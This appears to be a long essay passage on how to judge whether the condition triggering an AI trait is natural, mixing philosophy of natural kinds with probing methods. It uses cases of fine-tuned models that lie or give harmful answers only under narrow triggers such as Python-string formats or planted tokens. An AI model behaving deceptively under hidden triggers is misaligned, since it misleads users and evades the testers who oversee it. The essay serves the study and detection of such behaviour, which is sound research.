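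The theory gives limited support for two reasons. First, it concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, whereas Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on example answers. The learning argument covers both methods, but shard theory would have to be extended to cover training on example answers. Second, the theory may suit simple systems best. One participant in the discussion of *shard theory is it true for humans* accepts it for very basic reinforcement learners but wonders whether larger ones might develop higher-level goals. A model with such a goal might lie in many contexts that it represents quite differently, because lying served the goal in all of them.

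### Can training make any condition natural?

The most serious objection to this view is that training also changes what a model represents. Suppose someone draws 5,000 questions by lottery from a list of a million, then trains an assistant to lie only in reply to those. If the training succeeds, the assistant's activations must differ between the two groups of questions at some point before it answers, since identical activations would produce identical behaviour. The assistant may now have a "lottery question" feature, and if so, "honest except on lottery questions" is as short in the model's terms as the exception for Python strings. One could do the same with any other exception, and if every trait a model ends up with has a natural condition, calling a condition natural tells us nothing.

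A similar problem arises with animals. Tinbergen noted that experimenters can condition most of an animal's reactions, even those that are selective at first, to any stimulus the animal can sense.

A defender could accept the result and say that the assistant does treat lottery questions as a kind, which seems strange to us only because we didn't have its training. Someone who can inspect the feature will know exactly when the assistant lies, which is worth knowing. But both the Python exception and the lottery exception are natural on this view, so a tester who can't inspect the model has no reason to try Python strings before questions about lighthouses. The defender's explanation may also be circular. If lottery questions have nothing in common except that they put the model into a state that makes it lie, then the feature explains little about the lies, just as a "power to cause sleep"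 explains little about why opium makes people sleepy.

It seems better to require that the feature also serve other tasks. The Python exception passes easily, because a model has to recognise a request for a Python string to format the answer correctly. The lottery exception fails, because the model uses that feature only to decide when to lie. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a similar standard to images. It argues that non-robust features are less useful than natural ones because a network cannot learn good general representations from them alone.

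This requirement fits poorly with the animal cases, though. A female stickleback in the nest lays her eggs when the male prods the base of her tail with a trembling motion, and prodding her with a glass rod works just as well. She may use this pattern of touch for nothing else. Tinbergen thought that different innate reactions generally have different sign stimuli, so the requirement could exclude many of the conditions that made the view attractive. The requirement is also easy to satisfy artificially. A trainer could teach the assistant to answer lottery questions both falsely and in French, and the feature would then serve two tasks. To rule this out, we would need to say which tasks count as separate and worthwhile, and we would probably use human categories to do it.

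The remaining reply is to measure simplicity before the training that produced the trait. If the original model had a million features, picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million. If none of those features tracks the lottery, specifying the lottery exception means picking out an arbitrary set of 5,000 questions from a million, which takes about 45,000 bits. The Python exception is therefore natural if the original model had a feature for it, and the lottery exception is not. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could presumably follow an instruction to format text as a Python string before Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned them, so they must have been able to detect one. That doesn't settle how simply they represented it, which depends partly on how easily a simple classifier can read it off their activations.

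Ethologists similarly tested animals that had grown up alone. Tinbergen reports that in one cichlid species, a male raised in isolation would court a silvery ball, while males with normal experience never courted any model fish, however accurate. Experience had changed the condition for courtship, so only the isolated male showed the original one.

I think this is the strongest of the three replies because it makes the learning argument testable. A researcher could list the features a model represents before fine-tuning and predict which of them will trigger the new behaviour. The results with Python strings fit such a prediction, but they would be better evidence if someone had made the prediction beforehand.

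The reply requires choosing which stage of training to take the model's features from. The model that learned an invented token had no use for that token before its trainers introduced it, but it may have represented the token well by the time it learned the bad behaviour. A condition that mentions the token could therefore be gerrymandered relative to the earlier stage and natural relative to the later one. And if a trait forms while a model is first learning to predict text, the model's features may develop along with the trait. Going back to before training doesn't help, because a network with random weights has no ready-made feature for grief or Python strings.

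## Views that rely on neither set of categories alone

On both views so far, a condition is natural because of how people, or a particular model, sort inputs. Philosophers have also developed accounts of naturalness in which neither way of sorting settles the matter on its own. They weren't writing about language models, but we can apply four of their accounts to the assistant that lies in Python, and the results differ.

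### Divisions that exist whoever draws them

Theodore Sider took Lewis's idea further. He thinks the world has a structure that our categories may or may not match. Franklin-Hall, in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, quotes his claim that a successful match has nothing to do with a category's place "in human languages, conceptual schemes, biology, or anything like that". If so, people and models could both be wrong. People might be wrong to group all questions together, and the assistant might be wrong to separate out requests for Python strings, because the real division lies somewhere else.

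Sider also extends the ranking from properties to logical notions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can then ask whether conjunction itself, rather than the word "and", is more natural than disjunction. The length of the assistant's exception depends on whether the language has a word for "unless". On Sider's approach, there could be a correct set of logical words for measuring that length, whatever words people or models use.

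A realist of this kind would probably rank "any question" above "any question that does not ask for a Python string", even for a model that already has a feature for Python requests. But both conditions would rank very low, since questions are far removed from properties like mass and charge. This may not matter much, because Dorr and Hawthorne point out in *Naturalness* that words like "alive", "bird" and "parliamentary democracy" appear in successful scientific explanations, even though any precise version of them would plausibly be extremely unnatural. A realist could also follow Jonathan Schaffer, who treats all the sciences as equally good guides to the perfectly natural properties. If a science of language models used "request for code" as a basic term, the exception might then rank much higher.

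It is hard to see how anyone would find out where the real divisions lie. Realists usually take the categories of mature sciences as their guide, but Franklin-Hall objects that those categories depend partly on what scientists want to explain. For example, Robin Hendry has suggested that if early chemists had cared more about the kinetics of reactions, they might have classified elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. If real kinds don't depend on our interests but our categories partly do, a match between them would be lucky. Language model researchers care a great deal about lies and software, and their categories presumably reflect that.

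A realist could reply that scientists with bad interests will explain and predict less, which gives them a reason to change those interests. Franklin-Hall answers with two imaginary scientists. One wants to account for every detail and may put each individual in a class of its own, while the other cares only about the coarsest patterns. Both succeed by their own standards, so neither has a reason to change. Similarly, one tester might record the assistant's behaviour on each input and another only its overall rate of lying, and both records could be accurate. Real divisions may still exist, but if nobody can identify them, they are little help to a tester who has to choose a condition.

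### Natural relative to a theory

Barry Taylor proposed that a property is natural only relative to a theory, so we can't ask whether a condition is natural without naming a theory. Suppose that theory H is what people ordinarily believe about conversation, and that theory M describes how the assistant processes text, with "asks for a Python string" among its basic terms. The assistant's exception is then gerrymandered relative to H and natural relative to M. These verdicts don't conflict, because they are relative to different theories.

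Human-relative and model-relative naturalness are thus two cases of one relation. But people have at least a loose theory of conversation, while a model may have only features, so someone has to write theory M. Two researchers who study the same activations might choose different basic terms, and a condition could then be natural relative to one account of the model and gerrymandered relative to another.

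The main objection is that this kind of naturalness is too easy to get. Someone can write a theory with a basic term for any condition, such as the invented word "plain" for questions without the Python instruction. Dorr and Hawthorne consider a more general case, in which a philosopher accepts that one ranking of properties plays every role Lewis wanted, but also that there are many other rankings. One of these, naturalness*, is related to similarity* and reference* just as naturalness is related to similarity and reference. Dorr and Hawthorne think that nobody who accepts the original ranking should deny that the others exist. But the rankings need not have equal status, since on this philosopher's view perfect naturalness is itself very natural and perfect naturalness* is not. A follower of Taylor can't rely on this difference alone, because naturalness* does very well by its own standard.

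A defender can't use predictive accuracy to choose between a theory that uses "plain" and one that uses "does not ask for a Python string", because each can be translated into the other and they make exactly the same predictions. Counting only theories that some person or system actually uses would help, since it excludes "plain" for now, but it leaves the original dispute over whether to choose the theory people use or the one that fits the model.

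### Categories that serve many inquirers

Franklin-Hall also rejects Sider's kind of realism, but wants categories that don't depend too closely on one group's interests. Franklin-Hall identifies natural kinds with "categorical bottlenecks", which are categories that serve actual inquirers well and would also serve most "neighbouring agents", meaning inquirers whose aims and abilities differ somewhat from ours. The simplest pragmatist view instead identifies natural kinds with whichever categories best serve our own aims. On that view, if people cared only about picking out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, those four objects would form a natural kind, which seems absurd.

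There are two reasons to expect such categories. First, features come in clusters, so inquirers who care about different features of animals, for example, will often sort them into the same species. Second, some kinds have many uses. Neurons help to explain very different behaviours in snails and seals, so biologists with different questions would still need the category.

"Requests for a Python string" looks like a fairly good bottleneck. Programmers and people who study chatbot requests have a use for the category, and a model needs it to format the answer. The remaining questions have little in common, and hardly anyone would need a category for them except someone studying this assistant. So on this view, "lies when someone asks for a Python string" has a much better condition than "honest whenever nobody asks for one", although both describe the same assistant. Questions drawn by lottery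 are a poor bottleneck on this view, because even if an assistant trained to lie on them has a feature for them, almost nobody else has a use for the category.

But it isn't clear whether a language model is a neighbour. Franklin-Hall accepts that we decide how to measure the distance between agents and how close a neighbour must be. If models are too distant to count, the view becomes a more tolerant version of the case for human categories. If they count, people and models may agree only because the models learned from human text. This could explain the close match that Geng and colleagues found between human ratings of traits and a model's directions.

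Franklin-Hall has a good reply to part of this. The agreement doesn't have to be independent evidence of real divisions, because on this account a category is natural if it is useful to many inquirers. A category that serves a wide range of inquirers is also more likely to remain useful to our successors, who make up many of our neighbours and whose interests will differ from ours. Developers who replace their models every few months have a similar reason to describe traits in terms that will still apply to the next model.

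The reply doesn't help with behaviour that depends on a boundary outside the overlap. The model trained on an invented token had learned such a boundary, and a tester who considered only boundaries that both people and models would draw would have missed it. Requiring overlap therefore seems sensible when choosing a vocabulary for comparing models, but unwise when searching for their failures.

### Different rankings for different jobs

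Lewis expected a single ranking to do many jobs. Dorr and Hawthorne list eleven of his claims about naturalness and examine how many one ranking could satisfy. They stay neutral on the answer, but their list suggests a further position, pluralism, on which different jobs need different rankings. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) describes a similar split over natural kinds. Philosophers have given radically different answers when asking about the building blocks of the world, what everyday words refer to and the basis of induction.

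The Python exception shows how two of the jobs can conflict. Lewis claimed that the more natural a property is, the more it makes the things that share it similar. Requests for a Python string resemble one another, but the other questions, which include how to comfort a widower, who built a certain lighthouse and what 17 times 23 is, have very little in common.

Dorr and Hawthorne argue that, on a straightforward reading of Lewis's claim, a property and its negation are never both even moderately natural. Given any three things that are extremely unlike one another, at least two will either share the property or share its negation. But if we measure naturalness by length of definition, the two should be almost equally natural, because anyone who can define one can define the other by adding "not". So "asks for a Python string" is either far more natural than "does not ask for a Python string"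 or about equally natural, depending on whether we judge naturalness by similarity or by length of definition.

Explaining reference is another of the jobs, since Lewis held that natural properties are easier to refer to. Dorr and Hawthorne compare referring to a property to hitting a target. Some properties are like a large region, which speakers can hit even if their usage varies, while others are like a bullseye, which they hit only by using a word in exactly the right way. Honesty is presumably a fairly large region and "honesty except in Python strings" a small one, so people's use of "honest" would have to be very particular before the word meant the latter.

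Much odder categories can still help to explain things. Dorr and Hawthorne note that if someone packs all the jellyfish and spoons in a room into one box, being a jellyfish or a spoon helps to explain why a thing ended up there. Likewise, if a trainer deliberately rewarded an assistant for lying in Python strings and for lying about lighthouses, a condition that joined the two would help to explain its lies.

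Induction depends on how much a tester believes each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. It would be a mistake to rely on the simplest hypothesis alone. Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of treating all coin tosses as fair and independent, which is simple but makes a coin's track record irrelevant. A tester who treated the assistant's answers like this would still expect half of them to be lies after 10,000 honest ones. Dorr and Hawthorne find it more attractive to start from a weighted average of many hypotheses, with greater weight for the more natural ones:

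P(E) = Σ v_i · P_i(E), summed over all hypotheses i

Here P_i(E) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to the evidence E, and v_i is the weight of that hypothesis, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose a tester considers only "always honest" and "honest except when the answer must be a Python string". Both give probability 1 to 10,000 honest answers without the Python instruction, so those answers don't change the weights. A tester who goes by human categories might start with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and would then put the chance of a lie in the first Python string at 1%. A tester who knows that the model has a feature for such requests might start with 0.6 and 0.4 and put the chance at 40%, a difference due entirely to how the two testers ranked the hypotheses.

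A critic of pluralism could say that similarity and length conflict only on some readings of Lewis's claim. Dorr and Hawthorne consider another reading, on which we measure how similar two things are by adding up the naturalness of the properties they share and of the properties that only one of them has. A property and its negation could then be almost equally natural, because even very dissimilar things would share many natural properties. But on this reading, similarity does little to determine how properties rank in naturalness. If there were only 10 complete descriptions that a thing could fit, there would be 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 degrees of similarity to account for and 2^10 = 1,024 properties to rank. Many rankings would presumably yield the same 45 degrees. The pluralist can reply that we would have to use the other jobs to choose between those rankings, and that different jobs might favor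 different rankings.

One can also avoid pluralism by using naturalness for only one purpose. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, identifies the naturalness of a kind with its projectibility, roughly how well it supports inferences from observed cases to new ones. By this standard, the Python exception is natural to the extent that it helps testers predict the assistant. The standard would suit testers well, but we could not use it to decide whether "honest" is the right word for the result.

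### What a trait claim is for

Pluralism settles some disputes. If one person denies that the assistant is honest and another attributes its lies to a feature for Python requests, they need not disagree, because the first is judging the assistant's character and the second is explaining its behavior.

In other cases pluralism only shifts the dispute to what the claim is for. Suppose a developer publishes "this model is honest". A buyer may take it as ordinary English, a programmer may use it to decide whether to check the model's output, and a regulator may use it to compare two models. If the best rankings for these purposes disagree about Python strings, one sentence can't serve all three readers. Pluralism gives no reason to prefer one reader over the others, but it does give the developer a good reason to state the condition in full.

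Even a shared purpose may not be enough to settle whose prior weights were better. The testers who put the chance of a lie at 1% and at 40% both wanted to predict the same answer. To compare their weights, they would need to know how readily fine-tuning attaches new behaviour to features a model already has, and how simply this model represented a Python request before it learned to lie.

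## How to measure what is simple for a model

Researchers have studied both questions by experiment, mostly on models far smaller than today's assistants. Their main tool is the probe, a classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts whether the text has some property. For example, a researcher could collect several thousand requests, label each one by whether it asks for a Python string, run them through the model and train a probe on the activations.

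A probe's accuracy on new requests is an incomplete measure of simplicity because it doesn't show how much training data the probe needed. A probe might reach 97% accuracy after a hundred examples of one condition, but only after a hundred thousand examples of another. If both probes train on a hundred thousand examples, the two conditions will look equally simple.

### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count bits instead. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the model's activations for n inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree beforehand on a type of classifier and a way of training it. The procedure then runs as follows:

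1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any help, which costs log₂K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same classifier on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the classifier's predictions to encode the next, larger block. A label to which the classifier gave probability p costs −log₂p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot.
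4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the total cost is

L_online = t₁ · log₂K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

where p_i is the classifier trained on the first t_i labels. This total is the online description length of the condition. The shorter it is, the more extractable the condition.

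Here is an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first 100 cost 1 bit each under any condition. Under condition A the classifier learns quickly, and the other 900 cost 0.05 bits each, for a total of 100 + 45 = 145 bits. Under condition B they cost 0.9 bits each, for a total of 100 + 810 = 910. A cost of 0.05 bits means that the classifier typically gives the right label a probability of about 97%, while 0.9 bits means about 54%, which is hardly better than guessing. Sending the labels with no classifier would take 1,000 bits, so the activations save Alice 855 bits under A and only 90 under B. (In practice the cost per label would fall gradually from block to block.)

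Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared real grammatical labels, such as noun and verb, with labels assigned to each word at random. In the lowest layer, a probe predicted the random labels more accurately than the real ones (96.3% versus 93.7%), but the random labels took about 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. One layer up, the random labels took 515,000 bits and the real ones 96,000. A second method, which measures the size of the classifier directly, gave results consistent with the first. This suggests that conditions a classifier can learn from few examples also tend to have simple rules.

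Online description length is a practical substitute for the length of a definition that uses a model's activations in place of a dictionary. It still depends on vocabulary, since Alice and Bob would get a different total with a different classifier. Voita and Titov found that the totals were fairly stable across ten versions of their probe, so this dependence may be mild when the classifiers are similar.

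The proportion of positive cases also affects the measurement. If one request in 10,000 asks for a Python string, a classifier that ignores the activations and gives every request a 1 in 10,000 chance of being positive will encode 10,000 labels in about 15 bits. The condition would look very simple even if the activations contained no information about Python. Comparisons between conditions therefore need the same proportion of positive cases in each.

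### Which feature does fine-tuning pick?

A condition that is easy to extract might still play no part in what a model learns. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested the connection between ease of extraction and learning in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* by giving models two ways to solve a task. A target feature t always determined the right label. A spurious feature s usually accompanied t in the training data, and the examples where s occurred without t served as counterexamples to relying on s. The researchers measured how many counterexamples a model needed before it used t alone.

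One of their tasks was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because "ever" falls within the scope of a negation. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical because "ever" falls outside the scope of "not". The target feature was that "ever" fell within the scope of a negation, and the spurious feature was that the sentence contained a negation anywhere.

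Lovering and colleagues compared the spurious feature s with the target feature t by the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), where MDL is the minimum description length, estimated with the online method. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to extract. Across 20 pairs of features, models generally needed a smaller share of counterexamples in the training data to use the target when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, all language models from 2018 or 2019. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models tended to use it even if the training data contained no counterexamples.

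An artificial task gave a starker contrast. A small network read sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, the two features were about equally extractable, and the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the data. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept relying on the 2 even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data. Sending the 200,000 labels for that target took almost 400,000 bits, nearly twice as many as without a classifier, because the early classifiers made many confident mistakes.

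The result is partly to be expected, because Lovering and colleagues used how easily a model learns to detect a feature to predict how easily the same model learns to rely on it. Voita and Titov kept the activations fixed when measuring description length, but Lovering and colleagues let training adjust the whole model. They also note that they hadn't shown extractability to be the cause. For traits, though, ease of learning is close to what a tester wants to know. For the trigger that Dubiński and colleagues used, comparing the description lengths of the Python request and the template in the original model would give a reason to expect the model to learn one rather than the other.

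### Counting spaces

Developers also train assistants with rewards. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and rewarded it for writing a positive continuation if the target feature was present and a negative one if it was absent. A second model scored how positive the text was. The table shows, for four of their tasks, the share of counterexamples GPT-2 needed to earn a high reward on prompts that contained only the spurious feature.

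| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dash at the start | An even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | None |
| "Film" rather than "movie" in the heading | The heading begins with "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| A high score out of ten | The word "review" after the score | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
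| An even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | A dash at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |

The condition in the last task, "an even number of spaces near the start", is short in English and easy for a person to check by counting, but for GPT-2 it took about five times as many bits as the dash. Cruz and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be practically impossible to extract, and their measurements supported this. In the first row, where the same two features swap roles, GPT-2 relied on the dash without any counterexamples.

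The condition is probably difficult because one extra space changes the answer from even to odd, which makes a partial count useless. If each of the 11 tokens is equally likely to contain a space or not, someone who has checked ten of them still has only a 50% chance of being right. Most properties of text can be judged from a small part of it, as when a few words are enough to tell French from English. Recognizing the language also helps a model predict text in many ways, while whether the number of spaces is even hardly ever matters for prediction.

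The 50% figure probably makes GPT-2 look better at detecting the target feature than it was. With that share of counterexamples, a quarter of the prompts have both features and a quarter have neither, so the target is absent from three quarters of the data. A model that always continues negatively will earn a high reward on those prompts without detecting anything. Cruz and colleagues saw reward fall sharply on prompts with both features, and suggest that GPT-2 had learned to act as if the number of spaces were never even. Their results on prompts with only the target feature were also mixed for most tasks. A current assistant might do better because it can write out a count before answering, but a condition that takes a written calculation to detect is still not simple in the sense that a probe measures.

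### How preferences change with more training

The experiments so far take the original model as given, but Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how its preferences arise in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model to classify sentences using examples that fit either a grammatical feature or a surface one. In one task, for example, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". To find out which feature each model had adopted, they tested it on new sentences that had only one of the two.

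When nothing else distinguished the sentences, almost all the models could detect both grammatical and surface features, though those trained on less than 100 million words had trouble with two of the grammatical ones. But only the public version consistently preferred grammar, and even it often chose the surface feature. The trend also held when some examples contradicted the surface feature. The model trained on 1 billion words switched to grammar when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples did so, while those trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. The models trained on 1 million words never fully switched.

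The results only partly support the idea that larger models come to share our categories. The public version often classified sentences by the form of a verb in a particular position, even when the word "the" matched the label perfectly. But Warstadt and colleagues tested only a few features, all related to grammar or the look of a sentence. The models also kept a strong preference for one surface feature, whether the sentence was in title case. Like a request for a Python string, this concerns the form of a text and not its content.

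### Why the amount of data matters

These studies are now several years old, and more recent work tries to explain the pattern. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels. A rule p has a fixed cost L(p), the bits needed to describe the rule, and a further cost D(p) for each example, the extra bits that its imperfect predictions waste. With N examples the learner should choose the rule that minimises

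L(p) + N · D(p)

A simple rule wins while N is small, and a more complex but more accurate rule wins once the savings on examples cover its higher fixed cost. The change occurs at

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

As an invented illustration, suppose one in ten training examples for the assistant that lies in Python asks for a Python string and contains a lie, and the rest contain honest answers. The rule "lie one time in ten, whatever the question" needs about 0.47 extra bits per example to encode the answers, and the rule "lie when the answer must be a Python string" needs none. If the model already has a feature for such requests and the second rule takes only 100 more bits to describe than the first, the second rule becomes the better choice after about 213 examples. If the model instead had to use 5,000 bits to build the feature from scratch, the second rule would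 become better only after more than 10,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where a network could use the shape of the digit, its colour or a small watermark. The points at which the theory predicted networks would switch features and the points at which they did had a correlation of 0.976. These networks were trained from random weights, so the figure doesn't apply directly to language models, but Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lowers the fixed cost of some rules before fine-tuning begins, as the illustration assumes. Their theory also predicts that more data can make a network generalise worse, because a learner with enough examples can come to favour a complex rule that works only in its training environment. They observed this with the watermarks.

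A feature can have an advantage because it is easy for a network to extract, as well as because its description is short. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, calls this ease availability and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. The researchers could make a feature in their artificial data more available by multiplying its values. Networks then relied more on a feature that was right 85% of the time than on a less available one that was right 90% of the time. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer produced it and extra layers made it stronger. The earlier toy model of learning, which only added up weighted features, may therefore understate how strongly real networks favour features that are easy to extract.

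### Letting features compete

A more direct approach is to make features compete in pairs. Suppose that every positive training example is Spanish code and every negative one is English prose. A model trained on these could learn to detect either Spanish or code, and one can find out which by testing it on Spanish prose and English code. After many such contests, each feature i can have a strength s_i, chosen so that

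m_ij ≈ s_i − s_j

where m_ij is the margin, in log-odds, by which the model follows feature i over feature j. The strengths work like chess ratings, since the difference between two of them predicts the result of a contest that nobody has held.

An informal series of these contests covered 37 features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The features' calculated strengths predicted the winner in pairs left out of the calculation about 92% of the time with full fine-tuning and 96% with probes. Spanish beat code, and features that matter for safety, such as lying and flattering the user, were among the weakest. A classifier trained on examples of lying could therefore easily learn something else the examples shared. An AI system carried out most of the experiments with limited human checking, so the exact figures are provisional.

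Fine-tuning and probes ranked the features differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.63. Probe strength closely followed how far a feature moved the average activations. Fine-tuning gave much more weight to small planted marks, such as a random string that appeared once in a passage. A tester who used only a probe could therefore underestimate the sort of narrow trigger that makes a trait look gerrymandered. When two features were about equally strong, fine-tuning often produced a model that used neither, and repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used.

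### When the probe does the work

If the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough classifier can learn any condition from them, given enough examples. For instance, it could memorise which 5,000 questions were drawn by lottery, even if the model had no feature for the lottery.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random grammatical label, then trained the same probe on these labels and on the real ones. They called the difference selectivity:

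selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The more powerful probe was a tenth of a point better on the real task and far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels.

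The check can also reverse a conclusion about where a model represents something. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but were more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

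*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, still presents the same definition in 2026 and adds that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe has exploited. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the random control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task always gives it the same label, so the best classifier for the task simply memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels are really absent from the activations. Since the labels depend only on the word, activations that identify the word already contain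 what a probe needs to predict them.

For trait conditions, a better control would randomise labels among requests that are alike in other respects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict which internal states, taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning, will succeed when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels. Someone studying Python requests could likewise shuffle the labels among requests that contain a code template. If a probe did no better on the real labels, it would have detected only the template.

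### Features that a model has but doesn't use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Lovering and colleagues were motivated by a version of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence implies another. It classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the sentences contain the same words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. In the training data, the first sentence did imply the second in 90% of the pairs with overlapping words, so the cruder feature, word overlap, was usually good enough.

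This is why the extractability of one feature alone predicts so little. In Lovering's experiments, the ratio between the description lengths of rival features usually predicted the models' behaviour better than either length did. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) argue more generally, in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, that probing should measure how strongly a representation favours learning a given task, not how much information it contains. By this measure, fastText, an older and much simpler system of word representations, did better than BERT on some tasks. So it may be a mistake to ask how simple a condition is for a model without also asking what the model is going to learn.

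### Lists of features

Another approach is to list a model's features and count how many of them a condition requires. The earlier estimate that picking one feature out of a million takes 20 bits assumed such a list. Researchers usually produce one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ z_k · d_k

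Here b is a constant, each d_k is a direction of length 1, and z_k is how active entry k is. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in the standard version, penalises the sum of the z_k, so most entries stay at zero for any given input.

The number of bits a condition takes depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. A small dictionary might have one entry for code where a larger one has separate entries for several programming languages, an effect known as feature splitting. For the same model, "asks for code" could then take one entry, or 14 bits, in a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, but four entries, or about 75 bits, in a dictionary of a million.

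Feature absorption is a bigger problem for trait conditions. Suppose a model represents "code" and "Python string" as two perpendicular directions, and both are present with strength 1 whenever someone asks for a Python string. Using a separate entry for each adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single entry that points halfway between them can produce the same activations and add only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a combined entry for Python strings, and the "code" entry becomes active on all requests for code except those. The autoencoder's penalty creates this exception, so the "code" entry looks gerrymandered even though the model may represent Python strings as an ordinary kind of code.

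Dictionaries of the same size also differ between training runs, even on the same activations. If a condition takes one entry in one dictionary and five in another, neither number is the length of the condition for the model. An entry can still suggest a condition to test.

### What to measure, and at what stage

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a condition is natural for a model, and so is the number of dictionary entries. Relative description length is a better guide if the researcher compares rival conditions on the same kind of data, keeps the classifier simple and includes a suitable control. Contests between features are even closer to how a trait forms, because they use the same sort of training. They also work on models whose activations are secret, since anyone who can fine-tune a model through a developer's service can train it on examples that fit two conditions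 and then see which one it follows.

Training can create a feature for almost any exception, so a researcher should judge naturalness using the last version of the model before the training that produced the trait. Measuring again afterwards shows what the training changed. In an invented example, the Python condition takes 145 bits before that training and 140 after it, while the lottery condition falls from 990 to 150. The researcher could conclude that the training created the lottery feature and that the Python feature already existed.

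The later measurement is also useful, because predicting when the finished assistant will lie requires knowing its current features. For a trait that forms during pretraining, a researcher could measure the condition at several points along the way, much as Warstadt and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of text.

None of this yet produces the weights a tester needs. Under a common rule, a hypothesis that takes L bits to state gets a starting weight proportional to 2^(−L). By that rule, the tester who began with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 was treating the Python exception as 6.6 bits longer than plain honesty, and the one who began with 0.6 and 0.4 was treating it as 0.6 bits longer, so they disagreed by six bits. When Cruz and colleagues measured the same feature with five random starts, the standard deviation was between 5 and 12 for the film review tasks, and their totals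 also include the bits needed to send the labels. Such measurements can separate a dash from an even number of spaces, but they are too coarse to settle a six-bit disagreement.

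## Where human and model simplicity come apart

Some gaps between human and model categories are large enough to affect behaviour, though a difference of six bits may be too small to measure. In several experiments, a model's answers changed with a detail people would consider irrelevant, such as the format of the reply. In others, a model failed to follow a condition people can state in a few words, such as "when the question has a false premise". Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, where researchers know what the training data contained and can change it.

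### Formats and topics

The example of the assistant that lies in Python is based on the clearest of these experiments. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. The models rarely gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, but gave them much more often when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) asked for answers as Python strings. Even models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code gave some harmful answers in that format.

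The researchers also tried placing the questions inside the code of a small web application, adding a variable for the model to fill in, or noting that the user was a professional Python programmer. All three cues raised the rate of harmful answers in both models. In GPT-4o, the two code templates tended to have the strongest effect, and the note had a more moderate one.

The note didn't ask for any format, so "when the answer must be a Python string" describes the condition too narrowly. "When the conversation looks like programming" fits better, and people use that category every day. The condition's connection to the behaviour is still strange, because people wouldn't expect a programmer to get worse advice than others about boredom or an annoying husband, two of the test topics.

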